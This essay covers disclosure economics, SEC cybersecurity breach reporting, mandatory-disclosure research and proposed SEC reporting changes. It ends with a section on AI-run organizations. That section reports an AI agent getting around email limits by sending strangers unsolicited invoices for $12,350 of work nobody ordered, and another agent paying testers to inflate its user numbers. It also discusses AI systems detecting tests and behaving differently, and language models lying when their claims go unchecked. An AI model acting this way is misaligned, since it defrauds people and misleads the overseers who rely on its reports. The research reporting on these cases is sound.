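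Independent testing is the only one of these remedies that would have exposed Volkswagen, which had given regulators the results they asked for. The West Virginia study was cheap because anyone can rent a car and drive it. Large drug trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, so regulators can't routinely repeat them. Testers also need to know what to look for. An independent pilot could have flown the 737 MAX for weeks without triggering MCAS, unless someone had suggested simulating a faulty sensor.

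The tests should also be hard to predict. In 2017, the European Union began requiring emissions tests of new car models on the road, where traffic, weather and the driver's behavior vary. Software can still detect some of these conditions, but it can no longer recognize a test by checking whether the steering wheel is still.

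## How quickly do companies admit to data breaches?

American companies that report a serious data breach to the SEC typically do so about a week after detecting it. But investors have learned of many breaches only because someone other than the company revealed them, and other breaches probably never become public. Premise 3 (outsiders know that the firm is informed) is less likely to hold for a breach than for a drug trial, because nobody can register a breach in advance.

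A company that has said nothing about a breach may not know about it yet, since intruders can stay hidden for months. Or it may know and expect its silence to go undetected, since the theft of a customer database may never show up in the accounts. Disclosure can also harm the company (premise 2), because announcing a breach too early alerts the intruders that they have been noticed and may show other hackers where to look.

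When a data breach becomes public, the company often says when it learned of it, so researchers can tell whether it kept quiet. They usually can't tell whether a company withheld an earnings forecast.

### Attacks that companies kept quiet about

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied cyber-attacks on listed companies from 2010 to 2015 and summarized the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared attacks that companies disclosed promptly with attacks that companies knew about but outsiders revealed. In some cases, customers noticed that thieves were using their cards. In LinkedIn's case, the hackers published the stolen passwords, hoping other hackers would help crack them.

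| Average fall in share price | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The attacks that companies hid seem to have been about five times as damaging as the ones they disclosed. Some of the larger fall in share prices may be punishment for the secrecy, but the hidden attacks were also more severe on an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. A harder problem is that outsiders are more likely to discover big attacks, so the hidden attacks that nobody found may have been much milder.

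The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The calculation uses Dye's model, in which managers may have no news, and assumes that the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and some threshold. The average damage is 0.72% of the company's value, so the threshold is twice that, or 1.44%. For an attack that does exactly this much damage, disclosure lowers the company's value by 1.44%, while silence lowers it by 3.56% multiplied by the probability that investors already put on an attack. The two losses are equal when that probability is 40%.

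If one percentage point of the 3.56% drop was investors punishing the company for secrecy, the same calculation gives 56%. Either way, investors are rarely that suspicious unless something has leaked. If they think there is a 2% chance that a company is hiding an attack, its silence lowers its share price by only 0.07%.

Companies usually justify their silence by saying that the attack was immaterial. The researchers think the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosed breach. But companies in high-tech industries, where the risk of lawsuits is higher, were more likely to disclose. As with earnings warnings, fear of lawsuits can encourage either silence or disclosure. Companies with fewer analysts and weaker governance were more likely to stay silent.

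Delay also gives insiders time to sell. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on the news when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when disclosure was left to their discretion.

Share prices may be a poor guide to the damage from breaches, since studies have found that they fall, rise or don't react. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, instead compared the accounts of 338 attacked companies with those of similar companies that weren't attacked. Attacks led to higher spending, more debt and other liabilities, and lower earnings over the following year. Ransomware, which locks a company's systems until it pays, mostly hurt earnings by interrupting business, while data breaches led companies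 to raise money and invest in new systems. The companies' written disclosures only partly reflected these costs.

### Four business days from when?

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that added Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to Form 8-K. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The filing must describe:

- the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing
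- its material impact, or reasonably likely material impact, on the company, including on its finances

If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of getting it. It doesn't have to publish technical details that would hamper its response. Larger companies had to comply from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

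The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday, March 2. If it decides on Tuesday that the incident is material, it must file by the following Monday, March 9. If it investigates for two weeks and decides on March 16, it has until March 20. If it decides that the incident is immaterial, it doesn't have to file.

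The SEC requires companies to decide whether a breach is material "without unreasonable delay". It says a company would violate this by, for example, deliberately postponing the meeting of a board committee that has to decide. But it accepts that most companies won't be able to decide on the day they discover the breach. Outsiders can't see when a company decided, or whether it has decided at all. A silent company may have had no breach, a trivial one, or a serious one that it is still assessing.

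A company can also wait if the U.S. Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30, and then by 60 more in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on July 12, about twelve weeks after the discovery.

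### What companies filed

By early 2025, 26 companies had filed under Item 1.05, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and the average was 7.88. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, which was faster than the rule required.

Only seven of the 26 companies identified a material impact in their first filings, and two more did so in amendments. Twenty reported that intruders had accessed or taken data, but only six of those described the data or the intruders' target in the first filing. No company disclosed paying a ransom.

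Companies may have filed early to avoid an argument with the SEC about timing. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's corporate filings division, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. He suggested reporting the rest under Item 8.01, an optional heading for any other event a company wants to report. Debevoise's 2024 counts show how quickly companies responded.

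| Heading of the filing | Companies before the statement | Companies after it |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 (required, four-day deadline) | 17 | 9 |
| Item 8.01 (optional, no deadline) | 6 | 28 |

Since the change, readers can infer from a filing under Item 1.05 that the company thinks the breach is serious. The change also gives companies a reason to prefer Item 8.01, where they can announce a breach without saying whether it is material. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), which used software to classify filings by their content, found that about two-thirds of the incidents reported since the rule took effect appeared under other headings, mostly Item 8.01. edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* lists only 71 incidents at 48 companies under Item 1.05 up to June 2026.

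SEC staff also pressed companies for more detail, with mixed results. They asked the clothing company V.F. Corporation to describe all the material effects of an attack, and it amended its filing but added no material effects. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impact to report, but the staff disagreed. AT&T's position is defensible, since investors may care about the loss of nearly all customers' call records even before anyone can estimate its cost.

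*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) reports that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% around 54 filings under Item 1.05, from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. The gap makes sense, because a breach that would ruin a small software firm may barely affect a bank.

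These figures are rough, because Block didn't subtract the movement of the overall market. He also counted three filings by UnitedHealth as separate incidents, although they probably all concerned the February 2024 attack on its Change Healthcare unit. Follow-up filings usually contain less news, so including them may understate the reaction to a first announcement.

### The gang that reported its own victim

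In November 2023, a ransomware gang called ALPHV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders. It then filed a complaint with the SEC, accusing MeridianLink of failing to report the breach within four business days, and posted a screenshot of the complaint online. The gang had misread the rule, because companies didn't have to comply until the following month, and even then the four days would have started only when MeridianLink found the breach to be material. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its main systems.

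A ransomware gang resembles the well-informed opponent in Milgrom and Roberts's theory because it knows what it stole and can prove it. But the gang offers to keep quiet for money, so investors hear from it only if the victim refuses to pay. The disclosure rule gives the gang another threat to make before the company files. Filing removes that threat, which gives companies a reason to disclose quickly.

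### SolarWinds and the cost of playing down a breach

Debevoise reports that the SEC brought no cases for violating Item 1.05 in the rule's first year. Instead, it pursued companies that had made misleading statements about earlier breaches. The bank Flagstar said in a filing on January 25, 2021 that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. Flagstar corrected the filing 15 days later. It settled in December 2024 for $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

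The technology companies Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast had settled similar cases that October for about $7 million in total, according to Vaquill's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* (2026). The SEC found that Avaya had mentioned access to a limited number of emails when it knew the attacker had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Unisys had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew it had already had two. Half-truths like these, and like the land seller's statement about two roads in *Macquarie*, are easier to punish than silence.

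The attackers had reached all four companies through SolarWinds, whose software monitors computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the U.S. government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in the software's updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of overstating the company's security before the attack and playing down the attack afterward.

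Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity violates the rules on internal accounting controls, which exist to keep financial information accurate. He also dismissed the claims about the company's announcement of the attack, filed two days after it learned of the malicious code, because he thought the SEC was judging it with hindsight. He let the SEC continue with claims about a statement on the company's website that praised its password and access controls.

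The SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, before those claims reached trial, and can't bring it again (Vaquill's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)* gives the date). The ruling should make companies less afraid to announce a breach before they know everything, as long as what they say is honest.

### The campaign to rescind the rule

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda opposed the rule when it was adopted, and a resolution in Congress to overturn it failed, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 in May 2025 and repeated the request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

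The associations' best argument is that public disclosure can interfere with catching the attackers. Banks already face at least ten federal requirements to report incidents confidentially, which let the government warn other potential victims without alerting the hackers. The associations say the national-security delay is too narrow and takes too much work in the middle of a crisis. They also argue that early filings are unreliable, and there is some evidence for this. One company blamed a foreign government for its breach, then amended the filing to blame a criminal gang.

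Their argument from the filing counts is weaker. They conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because filings under it more than halved in 2025, while companies had made about 50 under Item 8.01 since the staff's statement. But the staff had told companies to use Item 8.01 for incidents they hadn't found to be material.

The associations also say that older rules, including Reg FD, would still protect investors. But a company that told nobody about a breach would comply with Reg FD. Without Item 1.05, a company could often stay silent about a serious breach until its next periodic report. If the SEC rescinds the rule but wants to keep some urgency, it could allow longer delays for confidential reporting and still set a final deadline.

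Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, by contrast supported related rules for investment advisers and funds, citing breaches at Fidelity and Prudential as evidence that such firms needed cybersecurity programs. The SEC withdrew those proposals in June 2025, according to CyberScoop's *SEC withdraws cyber rules for investment companies, advisers*. Amir and his coauthors had recommended tighter disclosure requirements in 2018 because companies were hiding their most severe attacks.

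SEC chair Paul Atkins doubts that Item 1.05 is useful or necessary, and in *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025), Covington expected the staff to pay less attention to it or revise it. The agency is cutting other reporting duties, and in November it proposed changes to its executive pay disclosure rules (SEC, 2026). To rescind Item 1.05, the SEC would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain why its earlier reasons no longer hold.

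The rule appears to still be in force in December 2026, and companies were filing under it that autumn. Astrana Health, a health care company, decided on September 22 that a series of attacks by callers impersonating its staff was material. It filed within a day, while still working out whether the attackers had taken patients' data, according to Earnings Feed's *Astrana Health Reports Material Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

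## Do mandatory disclosure rules make companies more transparent?

Mandatory disclosure rules can make companies more transparent, mostly where regulators enforce them, but some companies respond by leaving the regulated market. In the classic model, these rules would change nothing because every company except the worst would already have disclosed what it knew. If a rule has a measurable effect, at least one of the model's six premises must be false. A rule with no effect is harder to interpret, since companies may already have been open or may have ignored it.

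### The case for and against

A company has no reason to consider how much its reports help investors in other companies. Investors can use a chipmaker's sales figures to learn about its suppliers and rivals as well. Suppose a report costs the chipmaker $2 million to prepare, adds $1 million to its own value, and is worth $300,000 to investors in each of ten other companies. The report is worth $4 million in total, but the chipmaker won't publish it voluntarily.

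Rules can also require companies to report in the same format, so that investors can compare them, and set penalties for lying. These penalties support premise 1 (outsiders can check the claim). Rules also help honest companies, which may want to promise to report bad years as fully as good ones but can't easily make that promise binding.

The main argument against these rules is their cost, which is hardest on small companies because much of the work is the same at any size. Companies can also satisfy the rules with boilerplate, or avoid them by giving up their stock market listing. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information* adds that compulsory quarterly earnings reports may crowd out useful information that companies would otherwise release. A duty to publish test results can also discourage companies from testing.

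### The laws of 1933 and 1934

After the crash of 1929, Congress required companies to register new shares before selling them, and companies listed on stock exchanges to file regular reports. The economist George Stigler tested the registration requirement in 1964 by comparing shares issued in the 1920s with shares issued around 1950. In both periods, the average new share fell about 18% behind the market in its first year. The later shares did somewhat better over five years, but in most years the difference was too small to rule out chance. Their returns also varied less, which Stigler attributed to the law keeping riskier companies out of the market.

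That same year, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that Stigler's data contained errors and that the corrected figures favored the law. Neither side could separate the law's effects from those of everything else that had changed in 25 years, including a depression and a world war.

George Benston (1973) compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange: the roughly 62% of his sample that had disclosed their sales before the 1934 law required it, and the 38% that had not. If compulsory disclosure helped investors, the second group's shares should have behaved differently from the first group's once those companies had to disclose too. Benston found no significant difference and concluded that the law had brought investors no measurable benefit.

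His test covers only part of what the law did. The law also introduced penalties for false statements, which applied to both groups, so comparing the groups would not show any benefit from more believable figures. Still, the 62% are evidence that many large companies will publish an important number even when nobody can force them to.

### Companies that traded outside the exchanges

The 1934 reporting rules left out companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. Congress extended the rules to the larger ones in 1964. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared these newly covered companies with listed companies, which already had to report. Between the first proposal and the law taking effect, shares of the most affected companies outperformed listed shares by 11.5% to 22.1%. Their shares also gained about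 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

The larger estimate covers a long period in which other things could have raised these share prices. This is less of a problem for the smaller estimate. Some of the gain may have come from insiders, who could no longer exploit outside shareholders as easily, so the benefit to society was probably smaller than the benefit to shareholders.

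These companies could have published the same information before 1964. If doing so would have raised their share prices by several percent, the managers must have had some reason not to, such as benefiting personally from secrecy. Premise 4 (outsiders know which way the firm wants their beliefs to move) is doubtful when a manager gains more from secrecy than from a higher share price.

A change in 1999 affected much smaller companies. The OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system on which dealers quoted share prices, began to exclude companies that didn't file reports with the SEC or another financial regulator. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found that more than 2,600 companies, about three-quarters of those that hadn't been filing, left the board. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a market that didn't require reports.

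Shares in companies that stayed on the board and began filing became easier to trade. So did shares in companies that had already been filing, although their reports hadn't changed. Investors may have learned about these companies from the new filers' reports, or they may have trusted the board more once it excluded companies that told investors nothing. Either way, no single company could have produced this benefit by disclosing more. But shareholders in the 2,600 companies that left got no new reports and found their shares harder to sell.

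### Enforcement in Europe

In 2005, the European Union began requiring listed companies to use international accounting standards. Many countries elsewhere made the same switch, and early studies found that it made shares easier to trade. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) found that these gains were limited to five European countries that had strengthened enforcement at about the same time, for example by having a regulator review companies' accounts. Countries that changed only their standards gained little. Where enforcement was strengthened, shares in companies that didn't switch standards also became easier to trade, so enforcement probably mattered more than the standards.

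The same researchers studied two EU directives on market abuse and transparency in a 2016 paper. Member countries adopted the directives into national law at different times, mostly because of their own legislative procedures, so the researchers could compare countries that had adopted them with those that hadn't yet. Shares became easier to trade after adoption, and the gains were larger where regulation was already strict. The directives were supposed to make national markets more alike, but they widened the gap between countries with strict and weak regulation.

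Many sponsors ignored the American law requiring them to report drug trial results. A weakly enforced disclosure rule may even leave investors worse off than no rule, if they trust companies to obey it and so take silence to mean there is no bad news.

### Restaurant windows and mine safety

Disclosure rules can also change how companies behave. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, and some of its cities made the display compulsory. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and about 20% fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. For years this was a standard example of how well disclosure can work.

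Later research has undermined the health result. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended. They found the same drop in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. On their own, the higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may hesitate to deny an A to a restaurant that just missed it.

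A study of mine safety gives better evidence. In 2010, Congress required companies that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. A government website already published these records, so the classic theory predicts no effect. Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines. At the covered mines, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9%.

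Investors evidently hadn't been looking at the website. Share price reactions and mutual fund holdings suggest that the rule made them more aware of safety, which gave managers more reason to care about it. If the finding is right, where information appears can matter almost as much as whether it is public. But the gap between the two groups could have another cause. The rule followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine, and other listed companies may have improved safety because they feared similar publicity.

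### What these comparisons can't measure

Leuz and Peter Wysocki reviewed this research in 2016 and found very little evidence on whether disclosure rules benefit the economy as a whole. One reason is that most studies compare companies under a rule with companies outside it. If a rule lowers trading costs by 5% at the companies it covers and by 2% at their rivals, because investors learn something about both, the comparison shows an effect of only 3%. The studies therefore tend to miss these spillovers, which are among the best arguments for disclosure rules.

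The comparison can also overstate the rule's benefit. If investors move their money from uncovered companies to covered ones, the gap between the two groups includes a loss to the uncovered ones.

Governments also tend to introduce rules after scandals and crashes, when markets are likely to recover anyway, and often change several rules at once. This can mislead researchers. After the European accounting switch, they spent years crediting the new standards with an improvement that enforcement probably caused.

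### Does more frequent reporting help?

The United States is considering reducing mandatory disclosure, starting with how often companies must report. It has changed the reporting schedule before. According to the course materials *The SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, the SEC tried an early form of quarterly reporting and abandoned it in 1953, before the half-yearly reports of 1955 to 1970.

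Butler and Kraft, in *Reporting Frequency Choice and the Capital Market Consequences*, used 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973 to study how quickly share prices reflected a company's annual earnings. Prices adjusted faster at companies that reported quarterly than at those that reported every six months. When companies chose to switch to quarterly reports, their prices began to adjust faster, but the gain was smaller when the SEC forced them to switch. Companies that chose to switch may have had more to tell investors, or may have taken more care over their reports. Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and Huai Zhang (2012) studied roughly the same period and found that more frequent reporting also lowered companies' cost of capital.

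Critics say quarterly reports make managers short-sighted. Unilever stopped issuing them in 2009, and its chief executive at the time, Paul Polman, said managers no longer discussed postponing a product launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments. Some older American data support the critics. When new rules forced companies to report more often, those companies cut their annual investment by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, compared with average investment of about 9%. Their efficiency and sales growth then declined, so at least some of the abandoned projects were probably worthwhile.

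The results were different in Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that the requirement had no material effect on how much companies invested, but was associated with more analyst coverage and more accurate earnings forecasts. However, figures in CFA Institute's *Study Examines the Impact of Reporting Frequency* (2017) make it doubtful that the requirement caused the rise in coverage. From 2007 to 2009, the average number of analysts rose by 21.5% at companies that had to switch and by 26.5% at those that had adopted quarterly reporting voluntarily.

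Britain's quarterly reports were also less demanding than American ones. A British company could describe its position in words, without full accounts, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, treat the change as a test of more frequent but less burdensome reporting. Imposing or dropping such a light requirement may have little effect on investment, so neither result is strong evidence about the effects of a full 10-Q. The American evidence covers the right kind of report, but the companies studied are from more than 50 years ago, so no available evidence closely matches the change the SEC is considering.

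### Two reports a year instead of four

The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would let companies replace their three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with a single half-yearly report, Form 10-S. The new form would contain much the same information as a 10-Q, but for a six-month period, and an independent accountant would still review it. Companies would choose by ticking a box on their annual report, and the choice would last for one financial year.

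The SEC estimates that a company spends about $330,000 a year on three 10-Qs and would spend about $132,000 on one 10-S. It assumes that 20% of companies (1,195 of 5,976) would switch, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). If each saved the $198,000 difference, the total saving would be about $237 million a year. The real saving may be smaller, because companies prepare quarterly figures for their boards anyway and many loan contracts require them.

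Those contracts would also create a new information gap between lenders and shareholders. Lenders would still receive quarterly or even monthly figures in private, while shareholders waited for the half-yearly report.

Atkins (2026) says that companies and their investors should decide how often reports are worthwhile, and presents the semiannual reporting proposal as part of a plan to make companies more willing to go public (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?*, from NC State's Poole College of Management, makes a similar case, noting that 10-Qs contain a lot of repetition and that companies could still choose to update investors more often.

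This argument depends on unraveling. If investors want quarterly figures, they will pay less for companies that stop providing them, so only companies with a good reason will stop. In Britain, few companies dropped their quarterly reports soon after they were allowed to, which gives the argument some support. But the laboratory evidence suggests investors would underestimate how bad the news was at companies that did stop.

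The timing of the choice could make this worse. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year files its annual report in February or March, when the first quarter is mostly over. A manager who sees that the quarter is going badly could tick the box and put off the next compulsory accounts from May to August. The company could still announce quarterly earnings whenever they were good. Investors should therefore be suspicious of a company that suddenly switches, although many will switch only to save money, which will make the others harder to spot.

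### Almost everyone who wrote in objected

By the July deadline, the SEC had received more than 63,000 individual letters, and about 99% opposed the change. By August 8, the total was more than 170,000 letters, with 99.5% opposed, according to a tracker by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, described in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Many of these were form letters, and people who are content with a proposal rarely write in, so the percentage doesn't measure public opinion.

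Professional groups raised the more detailed objections. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that three associations of advisers and investment professionals warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) argues that fewer reports would make it harder to spot trends in a company's performance. Accountants pointed out that the proposal would eliminate two of the three reviews they now carry out between annual audits, leaving fewer chances to catch errors early.

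Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* argues that making the 10-Q optional is better than abolishing it, because the filing gives investors a standardized record that an accountant has reviewed, even though it rarely contains new earnings figures. Still, a company that issued only press releases for two quarters of the year would give investors no such record for those quarters.

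SEC chair Paul Atkins said in August that many of the letter writers misunderstood the proposal, which would make quarterly reports optional rather than end them, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Some of them may have missed that, but the choice would belong to the company. If it stopped publishing quarterly figures, an investor who wanted them could only sell the shares.

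### Smaller companies and executive pay

The change in reporting frequency is one of several the SEC has put forward in 2026. None of the changes below was final as of the latest information available on it.

| Proposal | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Optional half-yearly reports | May 5 | Still pending in late November |
| Lighter requirements for most companies | May 19 | Not final on September 1 |
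| Easier sales of new shares to the public | May 19 | Not final on September 1 |
| Less disclosure of executive pay | November 13 | Newly proposed |

The second proposal has drawn only about 30 letters, mostly favorable, but it could matter as much as the first. According to Cahill, the fullest requirements would apply only to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million. About 81% of companies, which make up only 6.5% of the market by value, would fall below the new threshold or otherwise be exempt. They could publish less about their business and their executives' pay, and wouldn't need an auditor's opinion on their internal accounting controls. That would weaken premise 1 for the small companies that the fewest analysts follow.

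Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* reported in May that the SEC had also sent the White House a proposal to end its climate disclosure rules. The agency adopted those rules in 2024, then suspended them while opponents challenged them in court.

The SEC wants most companies to report the pay of two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of the usual five. Companies would have to disclose an executive's perks, such as personal use of the company jet, only if they totaled more than $150,000 a year, up from the current $10,000. Companies could also value perks at the figures they already use for income tax, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Those figures are often far below what private flights cost the company, so an executive's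 flights could cost well over $150,000 and still go unreported.

The argument for disclosing less is reasonable for salaries but weaker for perks. Alexandre Mas studied the 1934 law, which made companies publish what they paid their top executives, and found that it didn't lower chief executives' pay and may have raised it, perhaps because chief executives could see what their peers earned. David Yermack found in 2006 that share prices fell by an average of 1.1% when companies first disclosed that their chief executive used the company plane for personal trips. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $55 million, far more than the flights cost. Investors seem to have treated the flights as a sign of how the company was run, and a $150,000 threshold would hide many similar perks because each one is cheap.

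## Would an AI-run organization leave outsiders an informative picture?

An AI-run organization could show outsiders far more than a human-run company does, but probably only if someone else decides what it must record and can inspect the records directly. An AI-run organization is one where AI systems make most decisions, keep the records and write the reports. No large one exists yet, so the evidence comes from small trials, games between language models, and the human-run companies that develop AI.

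### Small businesses run by AI agents

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a contest in which AI models devise their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By December 2026, its fifteen businesses, which include Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with seven AI agents, systems that can operate a computer by themselves. Each had $300, a computer, an email address, a payment account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. None earned anything from customers.

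One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, checked code that strangers had published online and emailed them free reports. When email providers limited its messages, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails those itself. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

The researchers recorded and published every message, action and step of written reasoning. In these records, the agent considers whether an unsolicited invoice is too aggressive and concludes that it is "a legitimate sales action". Human fraudsters rarely leave such a clear account of their thinking. But the researchers stopped the agent only after recipients complained about the spam. The seven agents had taken 27,053 recorded actions in three days, more than most people would read.

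Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow a phone app business. It spent $99.50 on testers to raise the number of users, and encouraged them to pay for the app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66. An investor who checked that figure would have found it accurate, but it was little evidence of whether anyone wanted the app. In a later trial, another agent's only income was $5 that it had paid itself.

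These agents misled people to meet a target and left good evidence of it. A large organization would have more controls and a reputation to protect, but its AI systems might also be better at hiding things, so any claim about how it would behave is an inference.

### Checking its claims

Premise 1 (outsiders can check the claim) is much easier to meet with AI systems because an auditor can test a copy. A regulator could run 10,000 imaginary applications through a copy of a bank's AI loan officer overnight to see which ones it turns down, which would be impossible with a human loan officer. The results would be good evidence if the copy was the same system the bank used, and if it didn't detect the test and change its behavior, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

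An AI-run organization's documents would be weaker evidence than a human-run organization's, because an AI system that writes all the emails, invoices and minutes can make them consistent with one another. The system also needs no human accomplices to falsify them, and an organization with few employees would have few potential whistleblowers.

Most organizations make some claims that outsiders can check and some that they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this mix with a game called MixTalk. One language model, the sender, is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of them checkable. It writes a message to another model, the receiver, which can check a few claims, at some loss to its own payoff, before it estimates all the facts. Each claim the sender makes lowers the sender's payoff a little, and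 the payoff drops a lot if the receiver finds a false claim about a checkable fact.

Mahmud and his coauthors then had one pair of models replay the game under different rules. When the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this last rule, so checking helped even though it encouraged omissions.

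### The cost of openness

AI would reduce the clerical cost of disclosure (premise 2), since it can draft a report in minutes that now takes staff hundreds of hours. But the proprietary cost might rise. Rivals' AI systems could read and use everything the organization published, and software is easier to copy than a skilled workforce. Instructions that make one organization's agents good at selling would probably work for a competitor's agents too.

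A secure computing environment could reduce the cost of disclosing trade secrets. Two AI agents could show each other their secrets while negotiating inside it, and the program would delete everything if they made no deal, whereas a person can't be made to forget a secret formula.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would reveal more under such protection. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention each one revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

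| What the inventor's agent learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| The environment isn't secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and a technical check passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

An unproved assurance that the environment was secure raised disclosure nearly as much as an assurance backed by a passed check. Seven models revealed more with the passed check than with the assurance alone, and three revealed less. All ten revealed less when the check failed. An organization built on these models might give its secrets to anyone who claimed to offer a secure environment, yet hold back from an auditor who could prove the environment was secure.

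### What it knows and what it wants

Complete logs would make it hard for an AI-run organization to claim that it had no information, because the information would be in the logs and the organization's AI systems could search them quickly. The logs would therefore support premise 3 (outsiders know that the firm is informed).

In Dye's model with evenly spread values, an informed organization withholds a third of its news if outsiders think there is a 25% chance that it has no news. If complete logs reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the organization withholds about 1%.

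This works only if outsiders know what the logs cover. Suppose they cover 90% of the subjects that matter, and the chance is still 25% for the other 10%. The organization then withholds about 4% of its news, and about four-fifths of the withheld news concerns unlogged subjects. If it can choose which subjects to leave unlogged, it will probably choose the ones most likely to produce bad news.

Logs also complicate what it means for an organization to know something. A warning sign may be spread across thousands of conversations that no person has read and no AI system has connected. It isn't obvious how a court would decide whether a company had been reckless about facts that only software had processed.

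Outsiders may find it easier to tell which way an organization wants their beliefs to move (premise 4) if it is run by AI rather than by people. An auditor can read an AI agent's instructions, whereas a chief executive can hide a plan to buy the company. But training also affects what an agent does, and its instructions don't show how. The agent with the phone app, for example, paid for users without being told to.

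An organization may also want different audiences to believe different things. An AI developer may want investors to think its models are improving quickly, and regulators to think the pace isn't dangerous. If it says nothing about the pace, outsiders can't tell which kind of news it is hiding. The centrist incumbent with challengers on both sides benefited from the same uncertainty.

### How AI readers treat missing facts

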